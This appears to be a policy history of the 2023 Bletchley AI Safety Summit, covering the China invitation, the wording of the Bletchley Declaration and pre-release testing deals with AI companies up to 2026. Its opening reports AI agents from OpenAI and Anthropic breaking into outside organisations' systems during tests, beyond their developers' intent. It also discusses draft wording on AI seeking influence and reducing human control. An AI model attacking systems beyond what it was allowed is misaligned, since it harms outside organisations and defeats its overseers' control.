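In October 2023 the government described AI agents, systems that carry out long series of actions by themselves, as prone to getting stuck in loops, but thought future ones might mount cyber-attacks autonomously. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents did so during a test of their hacking skills, breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The same month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

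Given these incidents, "speculation" is a poor description of the risk that agents will act outside the limits their developers set. The incidents also don't fit neatly into the summit's two categories. The government had classed cyber-attacks as misuse by a bad actor, but here the developers were running the agents and had not intended the attacks on outsiders. The summit was right to spend time on both categories.

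The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The OpenAI agents were already taking a hacking test, and none of the incidents involved lasting control over weapons, finance or anything else people's lives depend on. The likelihood of extinction remains as disputed as it was at Bletchley.

Some of the evidence supporting the critics in 2023 was in the government's own discussion paper. Officials cited medical algorithms that had misdiagnosed American patients and recommended wrong prescriptions, recommendation systems that had increased the viewing of extremist content, and criminals who imitated the voices of people their victims trusted. They even classed the medical and recommendation systems as examples of loss of control, because organisations had handed decisions to AI that did not do what they intended. The narrow agenda therefore left out harms the government knew were real.

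The harm done by that omission is harder to establish. It depends partly on how other forums and national regulators handled the subjects Britain left to them. Later hosts of the summit series also chose broader agendas. The harm also depends on what a broader meeting could have achieved in two days, and whether China and the United States would have signed a common text about surveillance or discrimination. The agents' attacks in 2026 do not settle the question, because a real risk can still take attention from people whom AI is already harming.

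## Inviting China

The government had limited the summit to frontier AI, a subject that China and the West could discuss, but it still had to decide whether to invite China. In September 2023, before the guest list was final, the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford (2023) called this the biggest decision facing British officials. She described a choice between inviting China and hosting a more exclusive gathering for the G7 and other liberal democracies. Britain instead invited China to only part of the summit.

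A meeting of allies would have been the easiest to run, because officials could have talked more freely about security and Sunak would have avoided a quarrel with his own party. But allies already discussed AI without China in the G7 and similar bodies, whose work the government had said it did not want to repeat.

A meeting open to all on equal terms would have given any agreement more weight, because every leading AI power would have shared in it, but the discussion might have suffered. At a workshop on the summit's aims held by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, several people wanted China there and one did not. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim listed the possible drawbacks of inviting China: other guests might be less keen to come, there would be more disagreement, and delegates might avoid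 some subjects in front of Chinese officials.

Garfinkel and Heim added that smaller side meetings could solve part of this problem, and Britain's summit worked roughly that way. China joined the general sessions but not the second-day group, chaired by Sunak, that agreed on testing new models before release. The drawback was that China had no stake in that agreement, the summit's most practical result.

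### From June to September

Sunak had at first said the summit would be for "like-minded" countries. By August his government was keen to invite China, according to a report in the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, relayed. Japan had told Britain it would not support the invitation because it thought the G7 should agree a position before China joined top-level talks. *Nikkei* mentioned a summit of G7 leaders alone as one alternative. Japan chaired the G7 that year and hoped to lead its Hiroshima AI Process, so it had its own reasons for wanting the G7 to finish first.

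Others encouraged Britain to engage with China. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the March letter calling for a pause in AI training, told The National (2023) that China was "limiting what AI can do" while the West stood by. He wanted Britain, the United States and their allies to work with China.

On 30 August James Cleverly became the first foreign secretary in five years to visit China. Less than a fortnight later, news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The man said he was completely innocent, and China called the claims a "witch-hunt". Sunak told MPs he had been "emphatically clear" with the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, that Britain would not accept interference in its democracy (Heren, 2023, *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*). Some Conservative MPs wanted the government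 to officially label China a threat.

Cleverly confirmed the invitation on 19 September, during this row. He argued that Britain could not protect its people from the technology's dangers while excluding "one of the leading nations in AI tech". Downing Street would not say whether it had invited President Xi Jinping himself, according to *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (Hughes, 2023). When reporters asked whether China now counted as "like-minded", Sunak's spokesman replied that it was an authoritarian country and "a significant challenge", and that Britain engaged with it only when that served the British public.

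The government was still negotiating China's role, and Beijing had reason to suspect that it would be limited. *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), published in the state newspaper China Daily a day before the announcement, had objected to any such limit.

### The October row

Beijing took weeks to reply in public, and events in the meantime made a refusal more likely. On 17 October the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. The next day Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for international cooperation and opposed "barriers and unilateral coercive measures", apparently a reference to the American controls.

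On 26 October, six days before the summit, Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden told the BBC that China had accepted its invitation. LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) quoted him as adding, "you wait and see who actually turns up". Sunak also would not promise that China would attend.

The same day, Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, asked him to withdraw the invitation. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quoted much of her letter, which said that Beijing had used technology to oppress millions of people and saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". Given its "cavalier attitude to international law", she wrote, "no reasonable person" would expect it to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. She added that Dowden had decided to remove the Chinese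 company Huawei from Britain's 5G network, and that the same concerns should have shaped the guest list.

Truss's best point was about compliance. A government that hides its AI work can sign a promise and ignore it, and the summit had no way to check. The comparison with Huawei is weaker, because Huawei's equipment would have sat inside British networks for years, while the Chinese delegates were coming to a conference.

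Other Conservatives made different objections. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engaging with China only made Britain look weak. Bob Seeley, another critic of Beijing, worried that China would "see what everyone is up to" and then do its own thing. But he still thought the invitation was "broadly good news" because he did not want to shut China out before the conversation had started (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*).

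Sunak defended the invitation in his Royal Society speech that day. He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, and that inviting China was "the right thing to do" even if it was not easy. His AI minister, Lord Camrose, told City A.M. (*UK minister*) that the world could not be safe if China had one method of ensuring safety and everybody else had another.

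Huw Roberts gave the argument in more detail in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a set of short essays from a London defence think tank. He wrote that if the summit agreed on measures to stop AI systems from giving out information useful for biological attacks, but China took no part, people could get the same information from a Chinese system. Roberts accepted that allies could make progress on many other AI problems without China, so his argument applied only to systems dangerous enough to threaten everyone.

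Some participants in the GovAI workshop saw another reason to invite China to the first summit instead of a later one. China was still working out its AI policy, and they thought it would be more willing to adopt international rules it had helped write. The other important forums, such as the G7 and the OECD, would probably leave China out. American chip controls would probably only delay Chinese developers.

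Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit by another London think tank, took a middle position, favouring the invitation without playing down the danger. Britain's cyber strategy had called China's technical development probably the biggest single influence on the country's cyber security in the coming years. Chatham House therefore recommended "a delicate approach" that kept China involved, took precautions and tried to win over doubters at home and among allies. It also thought Britain would benefit, because several G7 leaders were staying away and China's presence would make the summit more significant.

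Roberts's argument is the strongest of these, but it counts against part of what Britain did. If safety measures fail without China, the agreement on testing was the one that most needed China. Roberts had urged the organisers to keep this in mind when they decided whether to leave China "largely sidelined". Britain may have had little choice, though, because leading American developers and Sunak's closest allies were unlikely to discuss testing models for national security risks with a Chinese official in the room.

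### China at the summit

Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation. The UK government's guest list also included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

Wu spoke at the opening session, while Donelan and Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, listened from the stage. NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023) reported that Wu offered to "enhance dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides" and to contribute to an international framework based on wide consensus. Donelan called China's decision to attend a "massive" gesture. She compared AI with climate change, where countries acting alone would not have enough effect.

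The delegation also promoted Beijing's own plans. According to *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, by the state news agency Xinhua, it presented Xi's two-week-old initiative, planned bilateral talks with other delegations and asked for developing countries to have more say in governing AI. It wanted countries to give development and security equal importance. On that first day China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States and the other countries present.

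Wu's attendance on the second day was less clear. He did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph, and a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China. The next day the Chinese ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the Thursday, according to a Reuters report in Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). He was probably at Donelan's session, which was open to China. A British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries.

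Reuters reported several possible reasons for the silence. Dowden had said that China's presence "might not be appropriate" at some sessions for like-minded countries. Britain may also have wanted to present a united front, since China had not backed the testing agreement. Wu was also junior to the other participants. The Chinese ministry would not explain why China had stayed out of the agreement.

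Sunak told reporters that some had said Britain should not invite China and others that Britain would never reach an agreement with it. "Both were wrong," he said. He was right about the second group, since China signed the Declaration. But that did not refute Truss's prediction that China would break its promises.

The invitation did not drive allies away either. Japan had objected to it but still sent a parliamentary vice-minister, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo’s Participation* (2023) lists China among the main participants. Cuéllar's *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023) credited British officials with "a major diplomatic breakthrough", though as a roundtable chair he was not a detached observer.

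Beijing gained some prestige from its visit, as Duncan Smith might have expected. The day before the summit opened, Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023) quoted Chinese observers who took the invitation as proof of their country's importance in governing AI but doubted that the summit would achieve much.

### What China did afterwards

China kept its commitments under the Declaration, but they were modest. Governments had mainly agreed to study the risks, share what they learned and keep meeting. The Declaration did not limit what a country could build or require inspections. Chinese experts helped with the International AI Safety Report, the study commissioned at Bletchley. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on its advisory panel, which was made up of people nominated by governments and international bodies, and Kwan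 Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of its writers. China also attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, as did the Academy and Concordia AI, according to the participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

In Seoul, however, China did not sign the ministers' statement, which 27 countries and the EU supported and which went further than the Declaration towards setting thresholds for severe risks. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, did sign the companies' safety commitments there. Truss had warned of a government that would sign anything and then cheat, but China declined to sign the more specific text. Her prediction of cheating remains untested, because China has not yet signed anything at these summits that would be hard to obey.

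The positions reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China signed the closing statement and Britain and the United States refused. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, told a side event that AI safety should rise above "geopolitical interference", according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). But the Paris statement was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI, so China's signature is weak evidence of how willing it is to restrain dangerous models.

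Seeley's worry about what China would learn is harder to check, but the first day revealed little of value. Delegates discussed risks in general terms, and the government published summaries that evening. Britain kept the more sensitive discussion for the session that China did not attend.

The GovAI participants had hoped that early inclusion would lead China to support rules it had helped to write. Since then China has put much of its effort into an organisation of its own. Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at a Pacific leaders' meeting later that year. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. They see an ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI.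 China has not withdrawn from wider forums, and it took part in the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance that same month. But Xi had launched his own initiative two weeks before Bletchley, so China's plans were already under way, and a day or two at the summit did not change the direction of its policy.

The best later evidence for inviting China is the agreement the American and Chinese governments reached when President Donald Trump received Xi at the White House in September 2026. It provides for a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed both official versions. The Americans called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese called it an AI dialogue.

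The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected America and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Britain had reserved this subject for like-minded countries in 2023. A hawkish American administration now thought it worth discussing with Beijing, which suggests that Sunak's critics were wrong to treat all such contact as weakness.

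The talks have produced modest results so far. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi asked for coordination to keep AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that Trump told the Pacific leaders America opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, and that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled. Days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology.

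Very little of this can be traced to Bletchley. Trump and Xi reached their agreements in bilateral meetings, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems and prominent people in technology and politics had called for tighter rules. Biden and Xi had agreed to government talks on AI two weeks after the summit, but their officials were already preparing that meeting before the summit took place. Chinese concern about extreme risks also predated Bletchley, as prominent Chinese academics had signed the extinction warning of May 2023. Britain's invitation did lead the American and Chinese governments to endorse the same text on frontier AI, and it helped bring Chinese experts into the scientific report. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment was still arguing that Britain and China should work together on a narrow set of dangers, such as AI misused by terrorists or acting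 out of control.

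## Negotiating the Bletchley Declaration

The British government published the Bletchley Declaration at the start of the summit. The Washington Post's *Global Adversaries and Allies Reach First Agreement on Containing AI Risks* (2023) took this as a sign that the meetings would add little to what governments had already agreed. The timetable supports that reading. British officials had aimed to settle the wording by 25 October, a week before the summit, so the roundtables had little chance of changing it. The text was already fixed when the loss-of-control group suggested that governments might have to pause some frontier development.

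### How governments settled the wording

Britain circulated a draft to the countries it had invited, and Clifford and Black led the talks. The public record of the negotiations is limited mainly to excerpts from one leaked draft and Clifford's later recollections, neither of which shows who asked for a particular change.

Clifford told ChinaTalk that Britain had worked on two levels. The Declaration belonged to the first, which was global and included China. The organisers said from the start that they expected agreement at this level to be "thin". The second level was among Western countries, where he thought cooperation was already thick and getting thicker. Clifford went to Beijing with colleagues from the summit team, and they found both officials and companies more willing to talk than they had expected.

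*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), a Bloomberg article, quoted parts of the leaked draft, dated 16 October, and some of the papers circulated with it. The European Commission wanted a continuing process for cooperation on frontier AI safety and wanted any common approach to fit its own legislation. Britain hoped for follow-up meetings every six months and proposed an annual "state of the science" report, with experts nominated by participating countries. The Declaration mentions neither the six-month interval nor the report, which Britain announced separately.

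A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the UK government was close to a final version. The government still changed several phrases before publishing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| How people should develop and use AI | AI "must be" safe and responsible | AI "should be" safe and responsible |
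| Degree of possible harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Source of that harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Importance of misuse and loss of control | "the most significant of these risks" | "substantial risks may arise" |
| Nature of loss of control | AI systems may "seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
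| Systems for which developers have most responsibility | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| Evaluation metrics | "clear" | "appropriate" |

The word "dangerous" appeared four times in the passages Bloomberg quoted but does not appear in the final text. The description of loss of control weakened most. The National (2023) had highlighted the draft's warning that AI systems might try to gain influence and "reduce human control", which described a system acting against people. The final phrase, "unintended issues of control", could also mean an ordinary malfunction. One change arguably strengthened the text, replacing "significant" harm with "serious" harm, and the word "catastrophic" remained.

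Nothing in the record shows that Beijing asked for the Declaration's softer wording. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*, noted that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than the Declaration contains. They did not speak for their government, but any of the other governments could also have objected to the draft.

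Bloomberg published only excerpts, so it is also unclear whether the draft included the paragraph on wider harms, such as bias and threats to privacy. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo that the summit's scope seemed to have shifted late to include nearer-term risks, a change she welcomed. Harris told reporters after the summit that the United States had used the meetings to insist on some appreciation of the full range of risks. She was talking about the meetings, not the declaration's wording, but American pressure is a plausible explanation for the paragraph.

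The European Commission's wishes are easier to trace. Governments agreed that their policies might include "classifications and categorisations of risk". This suited the EU's AI Act, a law that sorts AI systems by risk. They also recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach, a phrase from the title of Britain's white paper of March 2023.

The governments left the worst disputes between Washington and Beijing out of the Declaration, which does not mention chip exports, openly released models, military AI or surveillance. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that Wu, speaking on stage that day, defended the open release of models and said every nation had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the remark about rights as an allusion to the American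 restrictions on chips.

### What each clause asks of a government

The Declaration does not legally oblige any country to act (UKTN, 2023). A treaty binds states because they intend it to, and its drafters usually show that intention with the verb "shall" and with articles on ratification and disputes. The Declaration has none of these, but its verbs still differ in strength. The governments use "affirm" five times to state beliefs, "encourage" once to ask others to act, and "resolve" four times to announce what they intend to do themselves, which is the closest they come to a promise.

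The Bletchley Declaration opens with the benefits of AI. In it, governments affirm that people should develop and use AI in a way that is safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", and list public services, food security, clean energy and biodiversity among the areas AI could improve. This is a statement of belief that commits governments to no particular action, so a critic could accuse a government that ignored it only of hypocrisy.

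The paragraph on wider harms covers issues including human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content. Governments called them all "critically important" and affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them. They welcomed the work of existing bodies but did not say who should act or by when. Campaigners in signatory countries can fairly ask what their governments have done since, but almost any answer would be consistent with the text.

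The declaration's definition of frontier AI closely follows the one in the government's introduction to the summit. It determines which systems the later clauses cover, though it contains no undertaking itself. Its reference to "today's most advanced models" is ambiguous. The definition covers every later model at least as good as GPT-4 if "today" means November 2023, but only a few models at any time if "today" means the date of reading. Dario Gil, IBM's director of research, complained at the summit that the term "frontier model" was not grounded in AI research and asked for more rigorous language.

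The plainest sentence in the text is the one on catastrophe. Governments stated that "there is potential for" catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental, without attributing the view to experts or softening it with "some believe". They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns, along with disinformation, and called it urgent to understand the risks better. Signatories can no longer claim that they have never accepted the danger, but the sentence does not oblige them to reduce it.

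The governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. They also encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities. Neither sentence commits a government to make a company do anything, and the companies were not parties to the declaration. AI:FAR, a Cambridge research programme, welcomed both sentences in its *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, but said the responsibility lay with the governments of the countries where rich technology companies are based as well as with the companies themselves. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the governments did not state it explicitly.

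The first part of the agenda is to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them. The second is for each country to build its own "respective risk-based policies". Governments expected these policies to involve more openness from companies, testing tools and more expertise in the public sector, but allowed them to differ with "national circumstances". The Declaration says only that the agenda "will focus on" these things. In the Chair's Summary a day later, the UK government wrote that the Declaration had "committed countries" to work on the shared evidence, which is stronger than the Declaration's own wording.

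In the rest of the declaration, governments resolved to support an international network of safety research and keep up a global dialogue, and they welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity. They ended by saying that they "look forward to meeting again in 2024". This is the only clause with a date, which makes it the easiest to check, but its verb is one of the weakest in the text. Most of them met again in Seoul in May 2024.

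### What a breach would take

In one of the Declaration's strongest clauses, the signatories resolve to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" on the risks of frontier AI, and to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on them. A government that signed the Declaration and then lost interest would breach no legal obligation.

A signatory government could stay away from the next summit without breaching the Declaration, because governments resolved to cooperate through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", of which the summits are only one example. It could also refuse to nominate an expert for the scientific report, which the Declaration does not mention. A critic would have a better case if the government let a company on its territory release a powerful model without any safety tests. But the government resolved to act only "as appropriate", and it could reply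 that action was not appropriate yet. The responsibility for testing also falls first on the developer.

The pledge to "intensify" cooperation requires little, because in 2023 most of these governments had barely begun to cooperate on frontier AI. One meeting at the United Nations or a research project with a neighbour would count as an increase. To break the clause clearly, a government would have to leave every international discussion of the subject, refuse talks with individual countries, and keep this up long enough to show that it was not a temporary lapse. Even then, no court or committee has the job of finding a breach, so other governments could only complain.

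Other parts of the declaration also leave governments room to avoid commitments. The text uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, and refers to existing forums and other initiatives in the same phrase four times.

### Counting the signatories

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Declaration. James and Suleiman (2023) gave this usual count for Reuters in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*. The official list has 29 entries under the heading of countries "represented". It carries no signatures, although almost everyone, including Sunak, speaks of countries having signed.

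Others count the EU as one of the countries. Henshall wrote of 29 countries, and Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* refers to 29 governments. A note under the official list makes that defensible, because it extends "governments" and "countries" to international organisations acting within their powers. The Washington Post and the Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* give 27 countries plus the EU, which is one too few, perhaps on the assumption that the 28 already included the EU. Six EU members (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) are also on the list in their own right.

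New Zealand joined the Declaration on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU. The UK government's web page, updated on 13 February 2025, now records this. The wording of the Declaration is the same as in 2023.

### Does the wording matter?

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published the harshest assessment. Its contributor called the Declaration "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes about AI", found only one real commitment in it, the resolution to work together for trustworthy AI, and argued that it added nothing to the OECD's earlier AI principles or to the recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 UNESCO members adopted in November 2021. In comments published by the University of Oxford, one academic wrote that "agreeing that AI is risky is no progress" and thought Biden's executive order was much more successful.

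The Lowy contributor undercounted the resolutions, since there are four, but was right that the paragraphs on benefits and wider harms added little that was new. The comparison with UNESCO is weaker than it looks because the United States had left UNESCO before 2021 and rejoined only in 2023, so it was not one of the 193. China is not a member of the OECD. Both countries had accepted common AI principles in the G20 in 2019, but those were general. The earlier texts predate ChatGPT and do not single out the most advanced general-purpose models or state that such models could cause a catastrophe.

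Defenders accept that the text is vague but argue that it had to be to win agreement. Meyer thought it unsurprising that the first declaration of its kind, a compromise between rivals with different legal systems, lacked firm commitments. Martin, the former cyber security chief, conceded to the Blavatnik School of Government that the text was thin on detail, but argued that no global principles would be worthy of the name without Beijing's signature. He also argued that the word "summit" had raised expectations too high by suggesting leaders haggling over a binding text. He thought Bletchley was more of a conference. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that sent a delegate, called the Declaration "real, if high-level, progress" towards a shared understanding.

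People who worried most about extinction had a different complaint. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, one reader gave the wording "maybe B+" because it did not mention an AI takeover or human extinction, but was much more impressed by the list of countries. The leaked draft supports this criticism. To get agreement, Britain gave up both firm commitments and the clearest description of the risk it most wanted to discuss. The claim that China and the United States signed one text on loss of control is therefore true only in a weak sense.

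Experts disagreed about whether this would lead to further cooperation between the United States and China. Sim's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* cites foreign policy analysts who thought the two countries might be able to put aside their differences, including one who hoped that AI and climate change would steady the relationship. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Henshall that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1968 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, although they were not on good terms. Drexel, however, argued that anyone who saw the two countries "coming together" had missed the larger picture, because Washington had declared "something close to economic war" on China over AI. He added that American diplomats often found China using common concerns, such as climate change, as bargaining chips. Trager's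 example shows that rivals can cooperate on a narrow danger, but the nuclear treaty, unlike the Declaration, has obligations that inspectors can check.

Clifford made a more modest claim for the wording. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, suggested to him that Bletchley had been an easy case because it is not hard to say that a new technology is important. Clifford agreed that this was fair, but he believed the timing had been unusually good. In late 2023, American export controls seemed to be working and China felt far behind. Its AI industry regained confidence within months, and Clifford doubted that Britain could have got even this text by the following May, though he wondered whether he was being too pessimistic. He thought it useful to have put something in writing while both sides were willing, as a "bridge" to less certain times.

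Some contacts between the US and Chinese governments followed the Declaration. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) lists joint support for UN resolutions on AI, one round of official talks, an agreement to limit the use of AI in the control of nuclear weapons, and more unofficial dialogues between experts. The paper does not show that the Declaration caused any of these, and the nuclear agreement concerned a subject the Declaration had left out.

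## Asking AI companies to open their models to government testing

The companies were not parties to the Declaration, so Britain dealt with them separately. Before the summit it asked them to publish their safety policies, and at Bletchley it asked them to let governments test their new models.

### The safety policies of October 2023

Donelan made the first request in the weeks before the summit. On 27 October her department also published a paper, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, so that readers could compare the companies' answers with good practice. It covered nine areas:

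- capability scaling, which means deciding in advance what dangerous abilities would oblige a developer to add safeguards or stop
- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- sharing information about models with governments and others
- security, including protection of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy it
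- a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- marks that identify AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- monitoring for misuse
- checks on training data

The department offered these as options and required none of them. On evaluations, it suggested that developers give independent outsiders enough time and access to test a model properly before release.

The seven companies that answered were the same seven that had made voluntary commitments at the White House in July. Those commitments covered red-teaming, security, vulnerability reports and the marking of AI content, so the companies could answer much of the British request by describing what they had promised Biden. The main addition was capability scaling, on which their answers differed most. In September, Anthropic had published a policy that sorted models into levels of danger, set tests and safeguards for each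 level, and committed the company to pausing training if the safeguards fell behind. OpenAI was still drafting its version, which came out in December. Google DeepMind published one in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025.

The French developer Mistral, Musk's xAI, Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit but published no policy in this round. Britain could not force them to, and it did not publish grades for the companies that had replied. The exercise still had some value, because outsiders could compare seven documents under the same headings and see which developers had not yet decided when they would stop.

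### The statement of 2 November 2023

The second request went to the session that Sunak chaired on the last day. Its result was the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a "chair's statement", which means that the host recorded what participants had agreed and nobody signed it. It names ten countries and the European Union, along with ten companies:

| Governments | Companies |
|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI |

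The participants agreed that new models need rigorous risk assessment "before and after they are deployed". Developers would devise and run safety tests, and governments would make sure that outsiders tested models too. The outside tests should take place before and after release and look for harmful capabilities, above all those that threatened national security or public safety. Governments planned to build their own testing skills and work towards shared methods. They would share results with countries where a model was going on sale, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

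Sunak told reporters that day that governments and companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. In June his government had gone further, announcing that the laboratories had promised "early or priority access". The statement of 2 November does not contain the word "access". It also does not specify how long before release testing should begin, which version of a model the testers should get, or what a company should do if the testers find something alarming. The companies had not even agreed in writing to Clifford's minimum, a model in the form the public would get.

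From Britain's point of view, the statement also gave the main role to the wrong government. Each government was to make sure that models "developed within their countries" were tested. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, that meant the United States. Britain was one of the "other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities", with which the home government would work "as appropriate". Any country where a model was in use kept the right to protect its own citizens, but the statement included no right for that country to test the model first.

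Britain probably could not have got firmer wording in November 2023. It had only just launched AISI, which would need months to build its tests, and under the statement the institute was to be ready for models due in 2024. But the government presented a shared intention as if it were a settled arrangement, and within months it became clear that it was not.

### Complaints, commitments and joint tests, 2024 to 2025

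In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that the companies wanted Britain to explain what tests AISI was running, how long they would take and what would happen if a test revealed a risk. Politico reported in April that Google DeepMind was the only big laboratory to have given AISI anything close to access before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country.

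Both objections had merit. Developers often finish a model only weeks before release, while competitors are preparing their own, and each outside tester adds a delay and another place from which secrets might leak. But the companies knew this when they made a general commitment in front of a prime minister in November, and the reports show that the commitment did not by itself make them hand over a model.

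The next summit tried to improve on it. In Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies, including nearly all the Bletchley ten and newcomers such as Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They undertook to do four main things:

- assess a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable
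- neither develop nor release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds
- publish a safety framework explaining all this by the following summit, in France

These commitments were more specific than anything the companies had accepted at Bletchley, and outsiders could check the last one. By the Paris summit in February 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, according to METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. On government testing, however, the companies promised only to consider results from outside evaluators, including "their home governments", "as appropriate". A footnote defined a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, so six months after Bletchley the text again gave Britain no particular claim to test American companies' models.

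Access still improved. In June 2024 Anthropic gave AISI its new model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before release. AISI shared its results with the American AI Safety Institute under an agreement the two governments had signed in April. The American institute made its own arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August (a date recorded by the EA Crux Project, an unofficial wiki), covering major new models before and after release. The two institutes published their first joint pre-release test, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November, and their second, of OpenAI's o1, in December. They tested both models' abilities in cyber-attack, biology and software development.

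By the end of 2024 Britain was doing roughly what Sunak had announced 13 months earlier, probably in large part because of its partnership with Washington. The partnership addressed Clegg's objection, because one round of tests could serve two governments, and it made it easier for an American company to show an unreleased model to foreign officials.

Britain also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July, and Google DeepMind agreed in December to share models and data with AISI for research. The memoranda also covered other things the government wanted from these companies, including help with public services and investment in Britain. None of them created a legal duty to submit a model for testing.

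A dispute in 2025 showed the weakness of the public commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the first, short account of its safety testing about three weeks later. In August about 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise of openness. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and no body existed to decide who was right.

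### The American order of June 2026

By 2026 ministers treated early access as settled. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister said AISI was one of only "a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's newest models, before release. Mythos was especially strong in cyber security. According to Westminster Brief, another minister told Parliament in May that AISI was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models.

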